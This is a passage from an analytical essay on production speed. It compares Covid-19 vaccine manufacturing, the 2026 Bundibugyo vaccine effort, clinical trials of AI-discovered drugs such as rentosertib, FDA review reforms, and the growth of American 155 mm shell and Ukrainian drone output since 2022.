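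Governments also restricted exports of finished vaccines. From January 2021 the European Union required companies to get permission before exporting doses. India largely stopped its exports from March until the autumn, as infections rose at home.

The Indian decision hurt COVAX, an international scheme to supply poorer countries, which relied heavily on the Serum Institute. COVAX had also paid for manufacture at risk, but later and with less money. It needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing and related preparations before the end of 2020 and did not get it, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. It aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not pass one billion until January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose. The lead time until most people could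 get the vaccine was well over twice as long in these countries as in the United States.

*Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic* argues that many manufacturers in developing countries were ready to help make the vaccines backed by the American programme, but that the programme's terms and company policies prevented them from doing so. Wider licensing would probably have helped, though it is hard to tell how soon, because new plants would have had to learn an unfamiliar process and compete for the same scarce materials.

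### The 100-day target in 2026

After the pandemic, governments and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Moderna's phase 3 trial alone took 126 days from the first injection to the application for authorisation. To meet the target, regulators would have to authorise a vaccine based on small trials and antibody levels, and collect proof of efficacy afterwards.

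On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak that has tested the target. No vaccine is approved for the cause, the Bundibugyo virus, which is a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI awarded its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute then took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of the University of Oxford's candidate, which uses the same technology as the Oxford/AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, compared with more than 160 days in the West African epidemic of 2014–2016.

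The later steps were slower. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine had reached the same stage 198 days after the genome was published. By 29 November 2026, DR Congo had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

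Matching the pace of 2020 is an achievement in a region with weak surveillance and much less money, but the time taken is about twice the 100-day target even before the efficacy trial has produced a result. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, write that faster design is not enough unless manufacturing capacity, trials, approval and finance keep pace. They had an interest in making this argument because CEPI was then seeking $128 million in emergency funding, but the dates support their claim.

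The response to Bundibugyo ebolavirus in the DRC uses several methods from the Covid-19 vaccine effort of 2020. The trial combines phases 2 and 3 and can test several vaccines under one plan. It enrols contacts of confirmed patients, who are more likely to be infected than the general public, so cases should accumulate sooner. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

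Less of the pandemic vaccine effort has survived in the United States. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises Operation Warp Speed for being temporary and specific to Covid-19, with no provision for later threats. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for research on mRNA vaccines. Madad calls this a dangerous reversal in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*. The cut does not affect vaccines already on sale, but it reduces the kind of preparatory research that made it possible to design a vaccine in two days in 2020.

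American regulators have also been less predictable. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, according to Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*. It later reversed course and, after its advisers unanimously backed the vaccine, approved it in August. Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warned that scepticism about mRNA could still limit the vaccine's use.

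mRNA vaccines still have some official support. CEPI is funding Moderna to develop one against the Bundibugyo virus, and the US State Department also backs CEPI's programme. The first doses had reached the Congo by the end of November and were due to enter the trial shortly.

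## AI-designed drugs: faster discovery, then clinical trials

The Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year because companies and governments shortened every step at once. In ordinary drug development, AI has so far sped up mainly the first step, finding a molecule worth testing. The trials that follow run largely under normal rules, without emergency funding or an epidemic that quickly produces enough cases to show whether a treatment works.

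### Sixteen years for one success

Researchers usually start from a *target*, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that they think contributes to a disease. Chemists search for a compound that acts on the target and refine it until they have a drug candidate. The company tests the candidate in cells and animals, then in people. Drugs go through the same three trial phases as vaccines, but phase 2 usually gives the first real evidence of whether a drug helps patients.

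| Step | Typical years | Share of total time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to candidate | 4.5 | 28% | |
| Cell and animal tests | 1.0 | 6% | |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 14% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 23% | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 21% | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 8% | 91.8% |
| Total | 16.0 | 100% | 6.7% of those entering phase 1 |

The success rates come from Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) and cover 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) gives an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval, and the trade association BIO has broken this down by phase. The one year for cell and animal tests is a rough figure.

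Other estimates are somewhat shorter. The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the whole process at 10–15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers, reports a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025.

By Amdahl's law, halving discovery time would cut the total from 16 years to 13.75, making the whole process 1.16 times as fast. Eliminating discovery time would make it 1.39 times as fast. With no change to discovery, halving the length of the three trial phases would save slightly more time than eliminating discovery would.

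The formula also leaves out failure. A drug that fails at the end of phase 2 has already taken more than 11 years, and the company may have to start again with a new target.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow the disease but don't stop it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, used one AI program to search patients' tissue data for a drug target and another to design a molecule. The target was an enzyme called TNIK, and the molecule is now called rentosertib.

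Discovery took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The firm Delphi Digital reports 12 to 18 months for more than 20 of Insilico's programmes between 2021 and 2024. The four to five years is an industry average, not a figure from similar projects run without AI, so how much time AI saved is uncertain.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The three rentosertib groups took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, according to its record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that side effects were about equally common in all groups, including the placebo group.

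PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the margins of error overlap widely (11 to 186 millilitres for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 for placebo). Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that develops over years.

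Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that Insilico launched the phase 3 programme in July 2026. About 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September, 15 months after publishing the phase 2a results, a gap nearly as long as the whole discovery stage.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that in China the company went straight to phase 3, skipping the phase 2b trial that would normally test the doses in more patients. This saves time, but the decision to start phase 3 was based on results from 54 patients who had taken the drug for 12 weeks.

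If the trial takes 16 months to enrol its patients, about the current industry average, the last patient would finish in early 2029. If the drug works, approval could follow around the start of 2030, roughly ten and a half years after Insilico began the work in about 2019. With discovery at the usual speed, the whole process would have taken about thirteen and a half years, so AI would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

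### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, made the first systematic count, looking at more than 100 companies built around AI and finding 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Their success rates were based on 21 of 24 drugs succeeding in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2, according to the review *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

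The phase 1 success rate, about 88%, is well above the industry's usual rate. The phase 2 result is very uncertain, because with only ten drugs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

More recent data show a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1, substantially more than the others. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had completed phase 3 to compare. The sample is small because it includes only programmes in which IQVIA could verify the use of AI.

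Few of these drugs have got far enough in trials to settle the matter. Haque and Sai-Palm presented a wider count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at a cancer conference in 2026. Of 117 drugs in human trials, 60 had completed phase 1 and only 8 had completed phase 2, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026).

One explanation for the pattern is that the two phases test different things. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, phase 1 chiefly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease.

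Critics such as Bender and colleagues have a less flattering explanation, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. They note that most AI programmes work on established biology and on types of molecule less likely to cause safety problems. Roland's data fit this, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. But drugs for well-understood targets should also do better than average in phase 2, and so far these drugs have not.

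A high pass rate in phase 1 isn't always a good sign. Across the industry, the rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor explains that this is partly because companies now look for early signs of efficacy and drop weak drugs sooner. A small company with one promising drug has a strong incentive to keep testing it. Roland replies that if AI companies were just pushing weak drugs forward, more of those drugs would fail in phase 2. That is a fair point, though it rests on the same small sample.

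AI drug discovery has had many failures. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that the AI company Exscientia helped discover, looked safe in phase 1, but *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that its developers dropped it. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of such setbacks, reports that Recursion's REC-994 had limited efficacy and that BenevolentAI, whose lead drug was disappointing, cut 30% of its staff.

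### Has any been approved?

No regulator has approved a drug that everyone agrees was designed by AI. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found no AI-designed drug with full US approval. Rentosertib is not among the 46 drugs in FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026), which runs to 9 October.

Whether the FDA has approved an AI-designed drug depends on what counts as AI, because the agency doesn't record how a company discovered its drug. On 23 September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib for a bile duct cancer. The drug came from Relay Therapeutics, whose discovery platform relies heavily on computer simulations of how proteins move. Someone who counts such simulations as AI could call lirafugratinib the first approved AI-designed drug.

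The same dispute surrounds zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion. Its discoverers used software based mainly on the physics of molecules. In June 2026 the pill beat an approved rival in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

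### Why better prediction may matter more than faster design

At Chancellor's success rates, companies have to start phase 1 with 15 drugs to get one approved. The table shows how many drugs enter each phase per approval, and the combined years they spend in trials and review. It assumes a drug that fails a phase spends as long in it as one that passes.

| | Drugs in phase 1 | Drugs in phase 2 | Drugs in phase 3 | Total years in trials and review |
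|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current success rates | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 68 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 68 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 75% | 9.4 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 55 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 56% | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 38 |

The successful drug accounts for only 10.5 of the 68 years, and the failures for the rest. Some drugs fail early, so the failures' true share is probably lower, but it is still large.

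So far, AI seems to have raised the phase 1 success rate, which reduces only the number of phase 1 trials. Companies still have to take seven drugs into the longer and more expensive phase 2 to get one approval. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would halve that number and cut the total years by 44%. To do this, AI would have to predict which targets matter in human disease, which is much harder to learn because most of the evidence comes from trials that take years.

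The costs follow the same pattern. Sertkaya and colleagues studied drugs from 2000 to 2018 and estimated direct spending on a successful drug at about $173 million. Including failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and adding the cost of tying up money for so long brings it to $879 million.

Companies can improve their choices without AI. Chancellor credits AstraZeneca's good run of approvals partly to a strict checklist that every project has to pass, starting with whether the company has the right target.

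Faster and cheaper discovery still has some value because a company can afford more attempts. This raises throughput if the company can find the patients and money to test the extra candidates, though most of them will also fail unless selection improves.

A higher success rate makes treatments available sooner when companies would otherwise have lost years on a drug that failed. This matters most for diseases that few companies are working on. It doesn't shorten the 16 years for a drug that would have succeeded anyway.

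### Forty days for a review

American regulators have tried to speed up the later steps. In June 2025 the FDA announced *priority vouchers* for drugs that serve national priorities, aiming to review them in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the agency approved the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib 40 days after the company submitted it.

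Forty days is very fast, but some of the work happens before the 40 days begin, because the company has to send in its manufacturing data and draft label about two months before the final application. A 40-day review would only cut the total in the 16-year example to 14.8 years, a speed-up of 1.08. But even a few months may matter a great deal to somebody with pancreatic cancer.

The main safety objection is that reviewers have less time to find problems in the data. The agency can't give every application this much attention, and staff who work on a voucher drug have less time for others. Critics also object that a company can qualify by cutting its price or moving production to the United States, which has little to do with how urgently patients need the drug.

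In June 2025 the FDA gave its own staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The following month, some employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. Reviewers save much less time if they have to check every reference themselves.

### Fewer animals and fewer trials

In April 2025 the FDA said it would phase out its animal-testing requirement for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins that bind to a specific target. Companies could use computer models and laboratory-grown human cells instead. Dropping the entire year of cell and animal tests would make the 16-year process only 1.07 times as fast, so a larger gain could come from predicting drugs' effects more accurately.

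*Need for NAMs*, which argues for such methods, collects failure rates from 25 publications on trials since 1963 to show how many drugs fail in people after passing animal tests. Those failures don't establish that the new methods predict better. In the field's best-known disaster, an antibody called TGN1412 nearly killed six volunteers in London in 2006, at a dose 500 times smaller than the one monkeys had tolerated. Neither the animal tests nor the laboratory tests on human cells that the company ran at the time had revealed the danger.

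In early 2026 the agency's leaders also announced that one large, well-run trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough proof, instead of two. This saves money and requires fewer patients, but it often saves little time because companies often run the two trials at the same time.

The second trial reduces the risk that a drug appears to work by chance. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in a single trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance in two independent ones. The FDA therefore relies heavily on the quality of the evidence.

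AI can make some measurements in trials more consistent. Drug Discovery News reports that American and European regulators have accepted AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists grade liver tissue samples, for assessing severe fatty liver disease in drug trials. Researchers still have to wait for the liver to change between the first sample and the last, which usually takes a year or more.

### Starting in China or Australia

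Companies can also begin testing in countries whose rules let them start sooner. In Australia, a hospital's ethics committee can approve most early trials, and the company then only has to notify the national regulator. Small companies there can get back more than 40% of their research spending through the tax system. Insilico gave rentosertib to its first volunteers in Australia in 2021.

China has expanded its capacity for early trials. According to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China*, applications to start trials of new drugs rose from 1,099 in 2020 to 1,830 in 2021, and approvals rose from 879 to 1,483. In 2025 the regulator introduced a 30-working-day review for certain innovative drugs, half the standard period. BioCentury's *ADCs headline first-in-human development at ASCO* (2026) examined 137 first trials in people and found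 that China was prominent both as a source of drugs and as a place to test them.

Starting a trial sooner saves a few months at most. Recruiting patients quickly at large Chinese hospitals can save more time, but other countries may not accept results from China alone. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve a lung cancer drug that had been tested only in China, and asked for a trial in several countries. Rentosertib faces a similar problem, and Insilico plans a separate phase 2b/3 study in the United States.

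### Finding the patients

None of this has yet shortened clinical development across the industry. Its median length fell from 10 years in 2022 to 8.9 in 2024 but returned to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolment took 16.3 months on average, up from 14.9 a year earlier. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between successive trials grew by three months. Companies use these gaps to study the results, decide whether to continue, raise money and prepare new sites.

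Part of the increase arose because cancer trials, which tend to recruit slowly, made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling in 2025. Cancer trials did recruit faster than before. AI may therefore have helped, but any gain is too small to show up in the averages.

Brian O'Dwyer, the IQVIA executive who wrote the article in Applied Clinical Trials, considers enrolment the best opportunity to speed up trials and thinks AI can help both to find patients and to shorten the gaps. His company sells such services, but there is some independent evidence that AI can help find patients. *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (Unlu et al., 2025) randomly assigned about 4,500 patients' records to ordinary screening or screening with AI for a heart failure trial. Staff using AI enrolled 35 patients, while staff without it enrolled 19.

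That is a large gain at one hospital group, but software can't add staff to run the appointments or persuade a patient to accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo. It also doesn't shorten treatment. If Insilico could enrol all 320 patients for rentosertib's phase 3 trial in one day, it might save 16 months, but it would still have to follow them for a year.

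## Shells and drones since 2022: imported inputs and military purchasing

The 155 mm artillery shell, the standard size for howitzers in NATO armies, is a steel body filled with explosive, and its design is decades old. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western armies knew how to make the shell, wanted many more and soon had the money. Four years later, American factories were making only about 2.6 times as many a month. Over roughly the same period, Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones a year to making millions.

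### Targets and output

In early 2022 American factories made 14,000 shells a month, just enough for Army and Marine training, according to Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025). The Army first aimed for 20,000 a month by spring 2023 and 40,000 by 2025, and output reached 40,000 by late 2024. By then the Army had set much higher targets, listed in The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*.

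| Date | Target for that month | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | | 14,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| March 2026 | | 36,000 |

In July 2025 the Army postponed the final target to mid-2026 (Minadeo 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*). The figure for March 2026 comes from the Pentagon's inspector general, who may count slightly differently from the Army, but on either count output had stopped growing. The United States has given Ukraine more than three million shells. At 36,000 a month, American factories would need almost seven years to replace them, even if nobody fired any of the new shells in the meantime.

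The European Union seems to have done better, though its figures are less reliable. In 2023 it promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered about half of them in that time. A Radio Free Europe investigation, republished by Naked Capitalism (2024), found that the EU's real production capacity might be less than half of what officials announced. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, put output at over two million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). That would be more than four times the American rate. But the EU's official goal is a capacity of two million, and factories may deliver fewer complete shells than their capacity.

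### A shortage that kept moving

One factory forges and machines a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive. The gun crew also needs a fuze and a *propelling charge*, the powder that drives the shell out of the barrel. None of these can replace another (their elasticity of substitution is close to zero), so the scarcest one limits how many shells an army can fire.

In March 2023 the scarcest input was machinery. Douglas Bush, who then ran the Army's weapons purchasing, said steel was plentiful and there was no immediate shortage of raw materials. Buying machine tools "the size of buildings" took longer, according to Defense One's *A Lack of Machine Tools Is Holding Back Ammo Production, Army Says* (2023), because few firms make them and those firms have long backlogs.

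As the Army bought machines, it ran short of propelling charges. The charges contain *nitrocellulose*, made by treating cotton or wood fibre with acid. The United States could not produce the grade modern charges need and imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. Major General John Reim, who oversaw ammunition production, told Breaking Defense in October 2025 that the Army had therefore revived an older charge, the "red bag", which uses a different grade. The Army also opened two propelling-charge plants, in Illinois and Florida.

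This got round one shortage but helped to cause another, of M6, a propellant used in the red-bag charge. *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain* (Minadeo, 2025) describes an Army report that found American production of M6 could not keep up with the extra demand, so the Army had to buy some from Canada.

By 2026, the metal parts that form a shell's steel body were "the limiting factor" in reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to the inspector general's report, as quoted in Army Times (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the output of each plant.

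| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

Production of bodies exceeded production of finished shells by about 10,000 that month. Some of the extra bodies may have been waiting to be filled, but the gap suggests that metal parts were not the only constraint. The Army had also missed its target for filling and packing shells. It expects new and modernised plants to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. If the Mesquite plant still makes no bodies by then, the other three will supply at most 71,000 a month, and about half of the expected filling capacity will go unused.

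Gun barrels could become the next constraint. They wear out as crews fire them, so an army that fires more shells needs more barrels. Peck (2026), in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*, reports that the Army is looking for more barrel makers because the government's only plant may not keep up.

The Army worked on several of these shortages at once, but each has its own suppliers, contracts and completion date. According to *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026), GAO concluded in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overall plan connecting munitions output and funding to what the forces need.

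### A shortcut that failed in Texas

The Mesquite plant was supposed to provide almost a third of the shell bodies. The Army gave the contract to a division of General Dynamics in November 2022, and the plant opened with a ceremony in May 2024. By March 2026 it had cost the Army $469 million and had not produced one body that met the specification.

Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the inspector general's explanation. General Dynamics proposed to buy existing machines designed for the older M107 shell and adapt them to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew the process was unproven but accepted it because they expected adapting machines to be quicker than ordering new ones. They called it a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity".

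Borrowing an existing design had saved time on the Liberty ship, but at Mesquite the hard part was adapting the machines to make a different product to tight tolerances. The delay was therefore partly technical, although the shell itself was well known.

The machines came from the Turkish company Repkon. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that General Dynamics would end the partnership, replace the equipment and spend $200 million of its own money. The Army now plans for 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from new sources by December 2028. With full output at the other three plants, that would bring the total to 100,000 a month, more than three years late.

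### Explosives nobody makes at home

Most 155 mm shells contain TNT, which the United States has not made since 1986. The Army will depend on imports until a new plant opens in Kentucky. It signed the contract for the plant in November 2024, with a ceiling of $435 million. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant* gives February 2029 as the completion date, seven years after Russia invaded Ukraine. That date calls for some caution because the builder is Repkon's American subsidiary. Almost three of the seven years passed before the Army signed the contract, so even a builder working twice as fast would not have finished until late 2026.

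Grade A nitrocellulose will take longer still. According to the Army report, a new facility in Virginia should start limited production in 2026 but not reach full capacity until late 2030. The Army's only source of nitroguanidine, another propellant ingredient, is in Germany. The Army is working to carry out the final chemical step domestically, but it would still depend on imports for the chemicals that go into it.

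In Europe the weak point is the supply of cotton. Nitrocellulose makers prefer *linters*, the short fibres left on cotton seeds after processing. Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, said Europe got more than 70% of its linters from China, according to Militarnyi's *European ammunition production depends on Chinese materials*. China's government is on good terms with Russia and could stop the exports.

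Europe is also short of plants to process the fibre. The European Policy Centre's *Running on empty* (2025) estimated that European plants could make 4,500 to 10,000 tonnes of nitrocellulose a year, while Europe and Ukraine together needed close to 20,000. These rough figures are hard to reconcile with two million complete shells a year unless imports or stocks filled the gap. A spokesman for the Czech arms maker CSG told the Kyiv Independent that powder was the bottleneck and shell bodies were relatively straightforward. The Americans at Mesquite did not find shell bodies straightforward, so the hardest input seems to depend on which production capacity a country has maintained.

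Companies can partly protect themselves. In July 2026 Papperger said Rheinmetall had a four-year reserve of nitrocellulose and was testing wood fibre as a replacement for cotton, according to Al Majalla. That helps Rheinmetall more than its competitors. Other substitutes are much further off. A US Army laboratory is trying to make nitrocellulose from bacteria, but *Armaments Center joins exploration of bacteria to combat nitrocellulose shortages* (Barth, 2026) reports that the chemists can produce only a few kilograms.

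### Who pays for an idle factory?

A company that builds a shell factory needs many years of orders to recover the cost. Armies tend to buy a lot of ammunition during a war and very little afterwards. In the mid-2010s the US Army was buying fewer than 3,000 shells a month. In December 2024 Kubilius said that Europe lacked the long-term contracts it needed to raise output much further (Diakonov, 2024, *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*).

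The companies' caution is reasonable. According to the Army report on propellants, the extra demand for M6 is "not an enduring requirement". In November 2026 Rheinmetall cut its plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, as Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026) reported. Earlier that month the company had lowered its sales forecast, partly because customers were late in accepting finished artillery ammunition. France was more helpful, paying the manufacturer KNDS to expand from 60,000 to 150,000 shells a year and ordering 50,000 shells at the same time, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026). But it did so almost five years into the war, and the extra capacity is due only by 2029.

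Signing contracts faster does not solve the problem by itself. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt 2025) compares production of four American missiles after the invasion. The Army ordered new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles within 20 days of getting the money in May 2022. But it had not bought any for 18 years, some parts no longer existed, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Army did not expect the missiles before mid-2026. Signing the contract on the first day would have saved less than three weeks out of four years.

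The production rate of the PAC-3 MSE, a far more complex missile for the Patriot air-defence system, doubled between 2022 and 2024. Loidolt attributes the difference to orders placed before the war, which had kept the factory and its suppliers working. Four missiles are too few to establish this as a rule, and they differ in other ways, but the Stinger is a clear example of the effects of closing a production line.

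Russia shows that much faster growth was possible. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimates that Russian output of artillery ammunition has risen more than seventeenfold since 2021 (*Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*, 2026). The estimate covers tank, mortar and rocket ammunition as well as howitzer shells, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figures. Russia also relied on imported cotton cellulose before the war, but it had state-owned explosives plants and a government willing to direct labour and money to them, much as the American government did in the 1940s. So Western output was limited largely by how much spending and disruption governments would accept, and how early.

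### From thousands of drones to millions

Ukraine's arms makers tripled their output in 2023 despite Russian attacks on their factories, according to an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, summarised in Euromaidan Press' *RUSI* (2025). Drone output grew fastest. Ukrainian officials put it at several thousand in 2022, about 300,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025, with more than 7 million planned for 2026. Output clearly grew, but the exact numbers are uncertain because officials sometimes mix drones delivered with drones ordered.

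Most of these are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera and flies the drone, which carries an explosive, into a target. An FPV drone typically costs about $500, a small fraction of the price of a guided missile.

This growth reflected how little equipment the drone makers needed, as well as wartime urgency. They could start in a workshop with soldering irons and 3D printers. They needed no forge, building-sized machine tools or explosives plant, because the army could attach munitions it already had. Rheinmetall planned a 155 mm shell factory in Ukraine during the same war, but after more than two and a half years the factory had not produced a shell and faced closure, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

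### A new version in weeks

Suppose Russian jammers begin to block the radio band a Ukrainian drone uses. The pilots lose several drones in a day and message the manufacturer, often directly. Its engineers fit a radio for another band, change the software and send a few drones to the same unit. The pilots fly them against the same jammers and report back. If the change works, the next batch includes it.

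Changing a drone's frequency or software can take a few days, and changing its hardware usually takes weeks. A major American weapon programme takes more than 12 years on average, but it involves developing a new product, while the drone manufacturer is altering an existing one. Larger changes to drones take longer. By August 2024 Russian troops were using drones that trail a thin optical fibre and so can't be jammed by radio. Ukrainian companies showed their own versions late that year but didn't supply them in quantity until 2025.

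Even so, hardly any step in this process takes long. The design is simple, and the engineers can use parts made for hobby drones. Several hundred companies make drones, so a unit that gets no answer from one can try another. Nobody is on board, and a failed test costs a few hundred dollars, so the army has little reason to demand the years of trials that the T-7A needs.

The government removed other delays in 2023 by simplifying the approval of new drones for military use, dropping import taxes on parts and letting manufacturers earn a profit of up to 25% on state contracts, well above the 8% that American aircraft companies had rejected in 1940. Charities and volunteers were already buying drones for particular units, and in 2025 the defence ministry began giving brigades their own monthly budgets. Units can also earn points for hits recorded on video, and spend those points on drones in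 an online shop. Manufacturers therefore find out quickly whether pilots want their drones, without waiting for a central office to rewrite a requirement.

The army accepts many failures in exchange for this speed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets. Jamming and bad weather cause many of the losses, and more testing would not prevent all of them. A cheap drone can still be worth using at that failure rate, but a trainer aircraft or a vaccine would be useless. Buying from many small companies also leaves units with incompatible batteries, controllers and spare parts.

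### Motors and magnets from China

Ukraine's drone makers were able to grow quickly because they could buy parts in bulk from China, which dominates production of small electric motors, the magnets inside them, lithium batteries and many of the cheap electronics. Russian manufacturers buy from many of the same suppliers.

Since September 2023 China has required export licences for certain drones and components, including some engines and thermal cameras, and it tightened these rules in 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to several rare-earth metals and magnets that contain them. In May 2025 President Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine but was still selling them to Russia. China's government denied favouring either side.

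China's export controls made drone parts more expensive and slower to get, and pushed manufacturers to buy through intermediaries. They have not stopped drone production, which almost doubled between 2024 and 2025. The same small motor can go into a racing drone or a weapon, so officials struggle to keep it from a determined buyer. But this gives Ukraine only weak protection, because China could restrict whole categories of parts if it accepted the loss of civilian sales.

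Ukrainian companies have responded by making more of the parts themselves, including frames, antennas, radios, flight controllers and some motors. In March 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 FPV drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components. But the magnets in Ukrainian motors and the chips in Ukrainian flight controllers still generally come from abroad. The American plan for nitroguanidine has the same weakness. A country can start assembling a part domestically in a year or two, but mines, magnet factories and chip factories take much longer to set up.

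Money was the more immediate limit by 2025. Zelensky told a meeting of arms manufacturers in The Hague that June that Ukraine could make more than eight million drones a year but could pay for far fewer. Faster design or more factories would therefore have added few drones at the front. Some allies, starting with Denmark, now pay Ukrainian companies directly to supply Ukraine's army.

### Copying the method in peacetime

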